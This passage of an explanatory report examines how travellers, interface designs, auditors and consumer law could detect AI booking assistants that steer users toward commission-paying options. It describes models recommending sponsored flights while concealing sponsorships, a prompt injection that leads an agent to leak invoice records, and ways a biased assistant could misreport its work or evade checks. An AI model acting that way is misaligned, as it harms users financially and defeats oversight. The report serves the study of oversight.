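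The television experiments measured ratings immediately after viewing, so they don't show whether people enjoyed the episode more or only said so, or whether any change lasted until the next day. They also covered only single sessions, so it is an inference that years of such predictions could change a person's tastes. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments in 2025 or 2026. *SimUSER* (2025) reports a related effect in 50 simulated users, who tended to rate action and horror films higher after scrolling through more than 20 pages of only those genres. But language models played the users, so this can't establish what happens to people.

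### What a satisfied user shows

If an assistant can influence what its user likes, her satisfaction is weak evidence that it serves her. Suppose the traveller would rate one hotel 3.5 out of 5 and another 3 if the assistant made no prediction. The assistant books the second because it pays a commission, and predicts that she will give it a 5. If her rating moves 30% of the way towards the prediction, she gives the hotel 3.6, more than the 3.5 she would have given the better one. A company that went by her ratings would conclude that the assistant had chosen well.

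Satisfaction can be weak evidence of alignment even without this effect, because a misaligned assistant may still do most things well. Suppose 5% of assistants are misaligned, and 80% of their users are satisfied, compared with 90% of the users of well-aligned ones. Learning that a user is satisfied lowers the chance that her assistant is misaligned from 5% to about 4.5%, while learning that she is dissatisfied raises it to about 9.5%. If influence on users' tastes raised the 80% to 90%, the chance would stay at 5% whether or not she was satisfied.

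### Advice that teaches people what they like

Good advice changes preferences too. A traveller who thinks she hates stopovers may take one in the Azores because her assistant suggested it, and discover that she loves the place. She now wants something she didn't want before, and the assistant has helped her. If we counted every change of taste as manipulation, we would also have to count a good librarian's recommendations.

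The television experiments partly support this reply. The displayed rating's effect depended on how reliable the system seemed, which suggests that people treated the rating as information. That is sensible for someone who hasn't seen the episode, but harder to defend for someone who has just watched it and should know better than any recommender whether she laughed. The rating was also made up, so these viewers could learn nothing real from it.

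In the bookshop experiment, most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. That result is equally consistent with genuine discovery and lasting influence. A better test would look at what users' new tastes have in common. If a travel assistant is teaching its users what they like, their tastes should shift towards good hotels whether or not those hotels pay commission. If their tastes shift mainly towards the hotels that pay, and the shift fades when they travel without the assistant, teaching is a poor explanation.

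There is also evidence that people who use a recommender keep a standard of their own. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' expectations correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. When a member later rated two of these films differently, the member's expectations had put them in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 56% for the site's predictions.

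A member's expectation might have influenced her later rating, just as a displayed number can. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. Members' expectations couldn't have influenced those old ratings, but still had a correlation of 0.67 with them. The recommenders did as well or better on these films.

The 551 cases come from 26,020 recorded expectations. Members had ignored 98.8% of the site's requests to record one, so those who responded may be unusually committed film fans. They also still chose their own films. Nobody seems to have run the same test on people whose assistant had been choosing for them for a year.

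## Which interface designs help users notice?

The MovieLens members wrote down what they expected of a film before watching it, so they had a record to compare with their later ratings. An assistant's interface could ask the traveller what she wants before it shows her a flight, or give her something to compare the flight with afterwards. To help her notice misalignment, such a feature has to make at least one of four steps easier: seeing the facts, comparing, paying attention, and attributing a loss to the assistant's aims. It also has to work when the assistant is biased, but most of the relevant experiments used agents that only made honest mistakes.

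### Showing the runner-up

An assistant that recommends one flight could also name its second choice and what the traveller gives up by not taking it, such as "$40 cheaper, similar hours". This gives her facts and a comparison, and she reads about two flights instead of forty.

How the assistant chooses the runner-up determines whether showing it exposes a bias. In the example with four fares, the assistant values a dollar of commission as much as three dollars of the traveller's money. It therefore scores the $340 fare at −340 + 60 = −280 and the $300 fare at −300. The $300 fare is its real second choice, so an honest display of the runner-up would reveal her $40 loss. But if the $395 fare paid a commission of $35, it would score −395 + 105 = −290 and become the runner-up. Everything on the screen would still be true, but the traveller would see a $340 flight beside a $395 one and think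 she had saved $55.

She can avoid this by setting the rule herself, such as always being shown the cheapest flight with similar hours. The assistant would then have to misreport the cheapest fare to hide the loss, and she could catch that by checking another site. She would still need something like truthful commission labels to learn why it preferred the more expensive flight.

The display should also cover the same points for both routes. The pilots who rejected the safer route because of turbulence apparently never considered how the storms beside the suggested route might develop. Listing both risks for both routes might have helped them, though that experiment didn't test it.

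Some users want comparisons of this kind. One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* complained that when an agent supplies the evidence, users can check only the path it took. Another suggested that the agent compare the options automatically, because people may otherwise take the first one they see. Neither comment is evidence that showing a runner-up helps people notice bias.

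### Checking the pick against stated criteria

If the traveller states her criteria before the assistant searches, the interface can check the assistant's pick against them. Asking for her criteria first also helps because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own.

The kind of criterion matters a lot. Suppose she asks for a fare under $400. Three of the four fares qualify, so the assistant can book the $395 one and cost her $95 without breaking her rule. If she asks for the cheapest fare with similar hours, only the $300 one qualifies. But people can't always say in advance what they want. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, several participants changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found.

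Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a written record of its steps with screenshots. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

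The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short explanation with links to the evidence. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
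| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process. Checking the process is a poor way to detect bias, because opening a travel site, filtering by date and choosing a flight are reasonable steps whichever flight the assistant chooses.

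For the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the agent's full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New display | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
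| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 | – |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when the participant found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

(Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The study treats 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The counts out of 24 follow from the published averages.)

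People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find any more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who missed an error with the new display were also more confident in their answer than people who missed one with the ordinary record. All of these results are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Only the difference in confidence has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88). Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

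The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. It showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. For example, an assistant could get a tick by writing "cheapest fare selected" when a cheaper fare was available.

Participants liked the list of assumptions. One learned from it, for example, that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when others were possible. But an assistant that had searched only the airlines that pay commission could leave that assumption off the list. Something other than the assistant, such as a second assistant from another company, has to fill in the list for it to expose a bias.

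### Pausing when several options fit

Even a request for the cheapest option can leave a choice to make. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water when three flavours cost the same. An ordinary agent puts one in the cart. The paper's agent, also called Morae, pauses, describes the flavours and ratings, and lets the shopper decide. The researchers designed it for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily watch what an agent does on the screen.

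Four such users first tried an ordinary agent for a week and gave it 576 feasible tasks. In 75 of these, several options matched the request and the agent chose one without asking. In another 107, the request left out something important, such as a travel date, and the agent left the field empty or used a default. The researchers later discussed three of the ambiguous tasks with each participant, and in 95% of these cases the participant had never realised there were other valid options. This figure rests on only about a dozen cases, and sighted users might notice more, but it is fairly direct evidence that users can be unaware that an agent has made a choice for them.

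At each step, Morae checks whether several options fit the request and whether the request is incomplete. If either is true, it gathers any details the user still needs to make an informed choice, then pauses.

Peng and colleagues compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, an agent then on the market, on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae paused at the right step in 70% of those that did, and Operator in 59%. About 40% of each agent's pauses were unnecessary or too early. Morae succeeded in more of the tasks that required a pause (66% against 51%) but fewer of the others (45% against 56%). Morae ran on GPT-4o, so a version with a current model would probably do better.

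In another study, ten blind and low-vision people used Morae, Operator and the ordinary agent. They made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the ordinary agent. They also rated themselves as more aware of the available choices with Morae. Tasks took longer with Morae, an average of 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator, mainly because people made decisions that the other agents had made for them.

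Pausing makes the options visible and requires the user's attention, but only for choices that the assistant treats as open. If two flights cost the same, a biased assistant could book the one that pays commission without pausing. It could also ask the traveller about the seat and the meal but not the airline, and these polite questions might make her trust it more.

### When to interrupt a long task

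An agent that books a whole trip may take dozens of steps, too many for the user to reasonably check. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should ask for confirmation. They first watched eight people check agents' work. Most looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

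Their model estimates how long this takes for each possible place to put the next check. In simplified form:

expected time = time to check + P(no error) × time for the remaining steps + P(error) × (time to find, fix and redo + time for the remaining steps)

P is a probability, and how much the agent has to redo depends on where the first error occurred. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total time. In the shopping task, for example, the agent had eight steps and an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so it would complete the first four without an error 59% of the time and all eight only 34% of the time. A check after step four takes a little time but can prevent the agent from building four more steps on a mistake.

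Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end in an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents. The average time per task fell from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the extra checks. The schedule cut task time by about 29% when the error came early, but added 4.5% when the error came late. These results show that well-timed checks save effort, but not that they help people catch more errors.

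The model assumes that a result is clearly either right or wrong, and that if a user approves a step, that step and all earlier ones were correct. Both assumptions are risky with a misaligned assistant. Two of the eight people the researchers watched failed to identify a problem with a hotel booking. In one ambiguous case, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which Zhou and colleagues describe as arguably suboptimal but not objectively wrong. A misaligned assistant could easily justify choosing a hotel that pays commission in the same way. If the traveller approves the booking, the model counts it as correct and looks for errors only in later steps.

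The model also schedules fewer checks as an agent becomes more accurate. An assistant that never clicks the wrong button but favours hotels that pay commission would have an excellent record and so get very few checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. For the traveller, that could mean a check before every payment above a certain amount.

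### What an approval request should describe

A well-timed check doesn't help much if the request leaves out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent reads a note containing malicious instructions and copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the user can't tell from the request what the file contains.

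Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that repeats the user's original restriction and shows exactly what the agent is about to do. It then describes the combined effect in plain words: the agent would send the auditor an attachment that came from the raw invoice records. The user can open the events behind each statement. The screen doesn't label the action as forbidden, so the user still has to decide.

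They compared this screen with three others in an experiment with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. In the table, d′ again measures how well people told the two kinds apart. Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, and refusing a harmless one counts as a false alarm.

| What the screen showed | Approved harmful requests | Approved harmless requests | d′ | Median time |
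|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

As the screen gave people more facts, they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just refusing more readily. Organising the same facts around the consequence seems to have helped a little more, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with that layout, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two layouts.

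This design improves on the checklist with green ticks because a separate monitor records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports that evidence is missing instead of treating the action as safe. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a user who relied on it would still miss some.

For the traveller, the request could read "This ticket costs $40 more than the cheapest similar fare in the search results". The monitor could write that only if the assistant had retrieved the $300 fare. If the assistant never searched that airline, the monitor could still list the sites that the assistant had searched. The traveller would also need to have told the system that price mattered, because the monitor compares actions with the user's stated rules.

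### Full lists at random

The interface could also show the traveller all forty flights for some bookings, chosen at random. For those bookings, she would have the facts, the alternatives and a reason to look at them. She would also get some practice at comparing flights and stay familiar with normal fares, a skill and knowledge she could lose if she delegated for a long time.

Suppose, as before, that commission changes a fifth of the assistant's picks, and that she recognises every biased pick when she sees the full list. If she gets the list for one booking in ten, each booking has a 2% chance of exposing the bias, and she needs 149 bookings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one biased pick. If she gets it for every third booking, she needs 44. Someone who travels once a month would take more than three and a half years to make 44 bookings, but an assistant that makes ten purchases a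 day would reach 44 in less than a week.

The interface should decide whether to show the list only after the assistant has committed to its pick. Otherwise the assistant could choose honestly only when it knew the user would see the list. The list also has to come from search results that the assistant can't edit, or the assistant could leave out the $300 fare.

### Planting bad picks

Random lists give the traveller more to look at, but after fifty honest picks she may stop looking. Airport screeners have a similar problem, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms at 2%, which suggests they become less willing to report a target.

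Many airports add recorded images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and many countries require this (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Airports also use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

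The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking helps explain this. People looked earlier at shapes that resembled the more common planted target, but they didn't inspect more of the display before giving up.

If this also applies to assistants, planting bookings with the wrong date would teach the traveller to check dates but not to notice inflated fares or bad refund terms, which would each need their own planted examples. The planted bookings would also have to be believable, which is difficult even at airports, where some of the added images look unrealistic.

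Fares are also more ambiguous than letters. An honest assistant might pay $40 more for a better connection, and a traveller who has just caught several planted picks might accuse it of bias. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planting works by making targets seem more common, which could lead to false accusations like this when the evidence is unclear.

The assistant shouldn't plant the bad picks itself, because it could let the traveller catch those and feel vigilant while hiding its real bias where she never looks. Whoever plants them also has to cancel any booking of a planted pick before she pays for it.

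### Short lists with a guarantee

Another approach keeps the list short but guarantees how often it includes the right answer. Statisticians call such a list a prediction set. Suppose a program estimates which animal is in a picture, and someone tests it on nine pictures with known answers. It gives the correct animals probabilities of 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 78%, 70%, 55%, 40% and 15%.

To make a list that includes the correct animal at least 80% of the time, we take the eighth-highest of these probabilities, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That is 40%, so the list for any new picture includes every animal with a probability of at least 40%. If the program gives a new picture 48% for cat, 42% for dog and 10% for bear, the list is cat and dog. If it gives 93% for cat, the list is just cat. In general, with m test pictures and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the probability in position (m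 + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the highest.

The guarantee holds on average over new pictures of the same kind as the test pictures. It holds even if the program's probabilities are poor, but the lists then tend to be longer.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested such lists with 2,751 people, who sorted pictures into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the program was right 84.8% of the time. In one version of the experiment, people had to choose from the list, while in another they could also select "Other" and give an answer that wasn't on it. They did better when they had to choose from the list, across the whole range of useful miss rates. When the list included the correct answer, they also did better with shorter lists, unless the pictures were very easy.

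*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why letting people choose "Other" didn't help. People sometimes found the right answer when the list left it out, but more often they got it wrong even though the list included it.

Narrowing can also help with a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game on a 10-by-10 grid, putting out one burning square at a time. An AI scored each burning square, and players could choose only those with a score close enough to the best one. The researchers tried different cut-offs to find the one with the best results, but the list had no guarantee like the one for pictures. With that cut-off, players did about 30% better than people without help and about 2% better than the AI alone.

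These experiments are good evidence that a shorter list can improve decisions, but they didn't measure whether people noticed a bad list. Someone who has to choose from the list will get the answer wrong whenever the right one is missing, even if she notices. A shorter list can therefore improve decisions without helping people notice a bad one, and may even give them less opportunity to act on what they notice. The wildfire game showed the forbidden squares in a faded colour, so players could see what they weren't allowed to choose. A travel assistant could do the same with the flights it rules out.

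A guaranteed list of flights would also need a record of the flights the traveller would have chosen from complete lists. If someone other than the assistant's maker kept this record and set the cut-off, a biased scoring rule couldn't break the guarantee, but it could still affect which bookings have the misses. Suppose the list includes her best flight 95% of the time, and a commission is at stake in 20 of every 100 bookings. The list could omit her best flight in five of those 20 and in none of the other 80, and the guarantee would still hold. Someone would have to measure the miss rate separately for the bookings with a commission at stake to detect this.

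## Can outside checks find what a single user cannot?

One traveller would need years of bookings to measure how often her assistant leaves the best flight off a list when a commission is at stake. A regulator or consumer group could collect enough bookings in days. This would be an outside check, a test of the assistant by someone or something other than its user.

### Ninety-nine users with one purchase each

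The traveller needed about 99 purchases, or about eight years of monthly trips, to notice an average overcharge of $10. If 99 people each buy one comparable ticket through the same assistant, their combined receipts contain about as much evidence. With 1,000 users who each book once a month, 99 purchases take about three days.

Pooling purchases across users can also reveal overcharges too small for any single user to detect. Detecting an average overcharge of $1 takes about 9,900 purchases, and a user who buys one ticket a month would need more than 800 years to make that many. A site with a million such users sells that many tickets in about seven hours.

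However, an auditor needs to have the receipts and know what a fair price would have been for each trip, since the 99 people may fly different routes in different seasons. If the auditor's benchmarks are too low, more receipts will only increase the auditor's confidence in the wrong answer.

Saved search results are a much better benchmark. Suppose commission changes a fifth of the assistant's picks, and honest mistakes cause an apparent loss in 2% of the rest. An auditor with a record of the fares on sale at the time of each booking could check 27 bookings and accuse the assistant only if she found at least three losses. She would catch a biased assistant about 95% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one about 2% of the time.

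This works for flights because most people agree that a cheaper seat on a similar flight is better. But two people who ask for a charming hotel may rightly get different picks, and collecting more bookings doesn't give the auditor a common benchmark for charm.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by making the requests themselves. They give test accounts specific preferences, such as wanting the cheapest flight that leaves after seven in the morning. Because they wrote the preferences, they know which flight is best and how much the user would lose with any other.

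They then send the same request twice and change only the commission. If the assistant picks the $300 fare when no fare pays a commission but switches to the $340 fare when that fare pays one, the commission is the likely cause. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so the auditors have to repeat the test. They should also shuffle the flights, because some smaller models systematically favour the first option listed, according to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026).

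Another method is to give the same task to different models, as Anthropic did in Project Deal's parallel markets. A gap in the results shows that one model serves its users worse, but that model may be less skilled rather than misaligned.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested for steering in simulated travel sales. One language model, told that it was selling for commission, wrote messages recommending travel packages. A second model played the traveller and read either one of these messages or a plain description of the same package. A fixed rule then converted the second model's impressions into a decision to accept or refuse. Over 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model as the traveller and by 3.5 points with another. The smaller difference became statistically significant only when Liu added more pairs.

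These figures probably overstate the steering in typical bookings, because Liu used close decisions that a message could easily change. The sales message also differed from the plain description in style, so some of the effect may come from enthusiastic writing rather than the commission. But the method can help show whether an assistant is steering people, which companies' usual tests can't. As Liu points out, bookings could rise because the assistant is finding better matches or because it is steering people successfully.

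Outsiders can't easily run such a test on a real product, because only the company can change the commission or the assistant's hidden instructions. Outsiders can vary the account and the request, or watch what happens when an airline starts paying commission. If the assistant can recognise test accounts, it may behave well only for them.

### Twenty-three models and two flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington gave 23 language models hidden instructions and had them play the assistant on a flight-booking website. The instructions named three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial, and encouraged the model to favour them without requiring it to. The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model had to suggest one of two similar flights, one from a sponsor at $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another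 airline at $500 to $699.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, user type and reasoning level. Some users seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon or a senior attorney, and others worked in fast food or a warehouse. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In a second test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight, but the models often brought up the sponsored one. The table's last column shows how often they then failed to disclose the sponsorship.

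| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The midpoints of the two price ranges are $750 apart, so a user who always followed Grok's advice would overpay by more than $600 per trip on average. A preference for particular airlines can't explain this, because the sponsors changed at random.

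In the second test, Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so a user who checked all of these facts would have found nothing wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these five models to recommend the sponsored flight, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned one. An auditor who tested only one of these behaviours would have got a misleading picture of the model.

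An audit's results also depend heavily on which test accounts it uses. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to other users. The gap was 57 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 62 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The paper gives several different rates for Gemini, but the gap is large in all of them. If all of an auditor's test accounts had belonged to warehouse workers, Gemini would have seemed far less biased than it was.

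All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may behave differently, so auditors would need to repeat the test whenever a company changes its model.

### The instruction mattered more than the money

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues told the models how much commission the website earned (1%, 10% or 20%) and how much money the user had. They then fitted a formula, similar to u(x) + k·b(x), that weighs the user's benefit against the company's. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was weaker and less consistent.

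*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by no more than 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by about 80 points.

An audit that changed only the size of the commission would therefore have found almost no effect, even though GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight to most users with $5,000 or more. The model seems to have followed the instruction to favour sponsors regardless of how much the company would earn, so k, the weight on someone else's benefit, describes some biased assistants poorly. To detect this kind of bias, an auditor has to remove the sponsorship or give it to the other airline.

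Auditors need to test what a model does as well as read its instructions. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, often more than 90% of the time. An auditor who saw only the instruction would have thought that these models were putting customers first.

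Maier and colleagues also found that small technical choices can greatly change an audit's result. They tested ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, and used other language models to judge the replies. At first they gave the judge too little room to finish its reasoning, and measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. Even after they fixed this, three judge models gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same 1,000 replies. A company given the highest figure could fairly cite the lowest, so auditors should publish the replies and the judging method along with the result.

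Users could counter this steering quite easily. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request that asked for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

This seems to support showing users more options, but most of the improvement may have come from a clear rule for choosing rather than from the table. Even without a table, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to 2.4% for the open models, while asking the model to act as an independent adviser cut it only to 20.1%. The cheaper flight was also always in the list the model received, and a table would not help a user if the assistant had never retrieved the best fare.

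### From the average to one ticket

Suppose an audit proves that commission changes a fifth of an assistant's picks. The traveller then knows there is a 20% chance that commission changed the assistant's pick for her last ticket, but not whether it did.

A truthful commission label would help her narrow down which picks are biased. In the earlier example, 25% of the honest assistant's picks paid commission, compared with 45% of the biased assistant's. That means 20 of every 45 commission-paying picks from the biased assistant are biased, so a labelled ticket has a 44% chance of being one of them. Unlabelled tickets can't be biased in this way. She still can't demand a refund on those odds, but she has good reason to check the labelled tickets or change assistants.

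Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If, compared with the benchmark, an assistant overcharges half its users by $20 and saves the other half $20, the average overcharge is zero. To find the bias, the auditor would have to know which groups to compare and look at each one separately.

### A second assistant

The traveller can check the particular ticket she cares about by sending the same request to a second assistant, without revealing the first one's pick. The second assistant should belong to a company with no stake in the sale. It should also search for flights itself, because it can't find a missing fare by reading the first assistant's list.

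If it finds a $300 fare with similar hours, she can look up the fare herself, so she doesn't need to trust either assistant. Disagreement is less useful when the choice is a matter of judgement. Suppose two assistants each choose the better of two hotels 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 choices, the second assistant will contradict nine of the first one's good picks and nine of its bad ones. If the traveller rejects the first assistant's advice whenever the two assistants disagree, she will reject as much good advice as bad.

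People may well react like this, as readers in Lee and colleagues' study did when AI-written passages disagreed. Those passages all came from the same AI, so readers might make better use of a second assistant they knew to be independent. The traveller can also ask the second assistant for something she can check rather than for its general opinion, such as a cheaper flight with similar hours.

A second assistant doesn't help if it shares the first one's bias. Based on the rates in Wu and colleagues' flight test, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen-3 Next would both recommend the sponsored flight at least 53% of the time if they had the same sponsor, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Assistants can also share a bias without sharing a sponsor. In Zac and Gal's study, ChatGPT and Gemini both drew shoppers towards established brands.

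Using a model from a different maker doesn't guarantee independence either. Maier and colleagues told 12 models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, if they believed this would benefit the user. The models named such lenders or loans in 1,158 of 1,200 replies to people in financial trouble. But in Wu and colleagues' version of this test, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, while the other models did at least 60% of the time. Someone has to test which models make different mistakes before a user can rely on one to check another.

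### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses human monitoring of AI only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, which the European Commission has put online, requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

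These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas, which include parts of education, hiring and credit scoring. They take effect on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. An ordinary flight-booking assistant would normally fall outside both groups.

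Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much even where the rule applies, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions can't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could check compliance, from a simple checklist to a costly experiment. Only an experiment would show whether overseers notice bad decisions.

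General consumer law matters more for the traveller and already applies. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under this guidance, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

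One example in the guidance is an agent that finds people the cheapest deals. Under the guidance, the business should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, and be open about how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. This would help the traveller with two of the steps to noticing, because she could see which airlines were missing and who might gain from the pick. But the guidance doesn't ask businesses to keep a record of the rejected fares or let outside auditors see their records.

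The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) also warns that people who delegate to an agent for a long time may become less able to notice errors or misalignment with their preferences, unless designers include clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override the agent. It offers no new measurements of this, but it states that steering which harms consumers' economic interests is likely to be unlawful.

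American law addresses some of the same problems. Wu and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 complaint against the website LendEDU as an example of deceptive advertising, in which a ranking looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. An assistant that recommends a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsorship could raise the same problem. Bartholomew reported in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* in May 2026 that Congress was considering bills to make companies reveal how they trained their models. Such disclosure alone wouldn't have exposed the steering in the flight study, because the steering came from an instruction the researchers gave the models after training.

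On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly 20 new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would cover online shops and booking sites. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect people well when they use AI agents.

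A duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary, would go further than these disclosure rules. Some legal scholars have proposed extending such duties to technology companies. A company that discloses its commissions can still let them influence its assistant's picks, but a strict duty of loyalty would require it to ignore them (k = 0 in the formula). Liu points to a similar rule in European finance, "best execution", which requires firms to seek the best available result when they trade for clients.

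Such a duty would be hard to enforce without records. The traveller or a regulator would need a list of the flights the assistant found, the commission on each, and the instructions it had at the time to prove that it had put a commission first. The company holds this information, and it doesn't appear on a receipt for $340.
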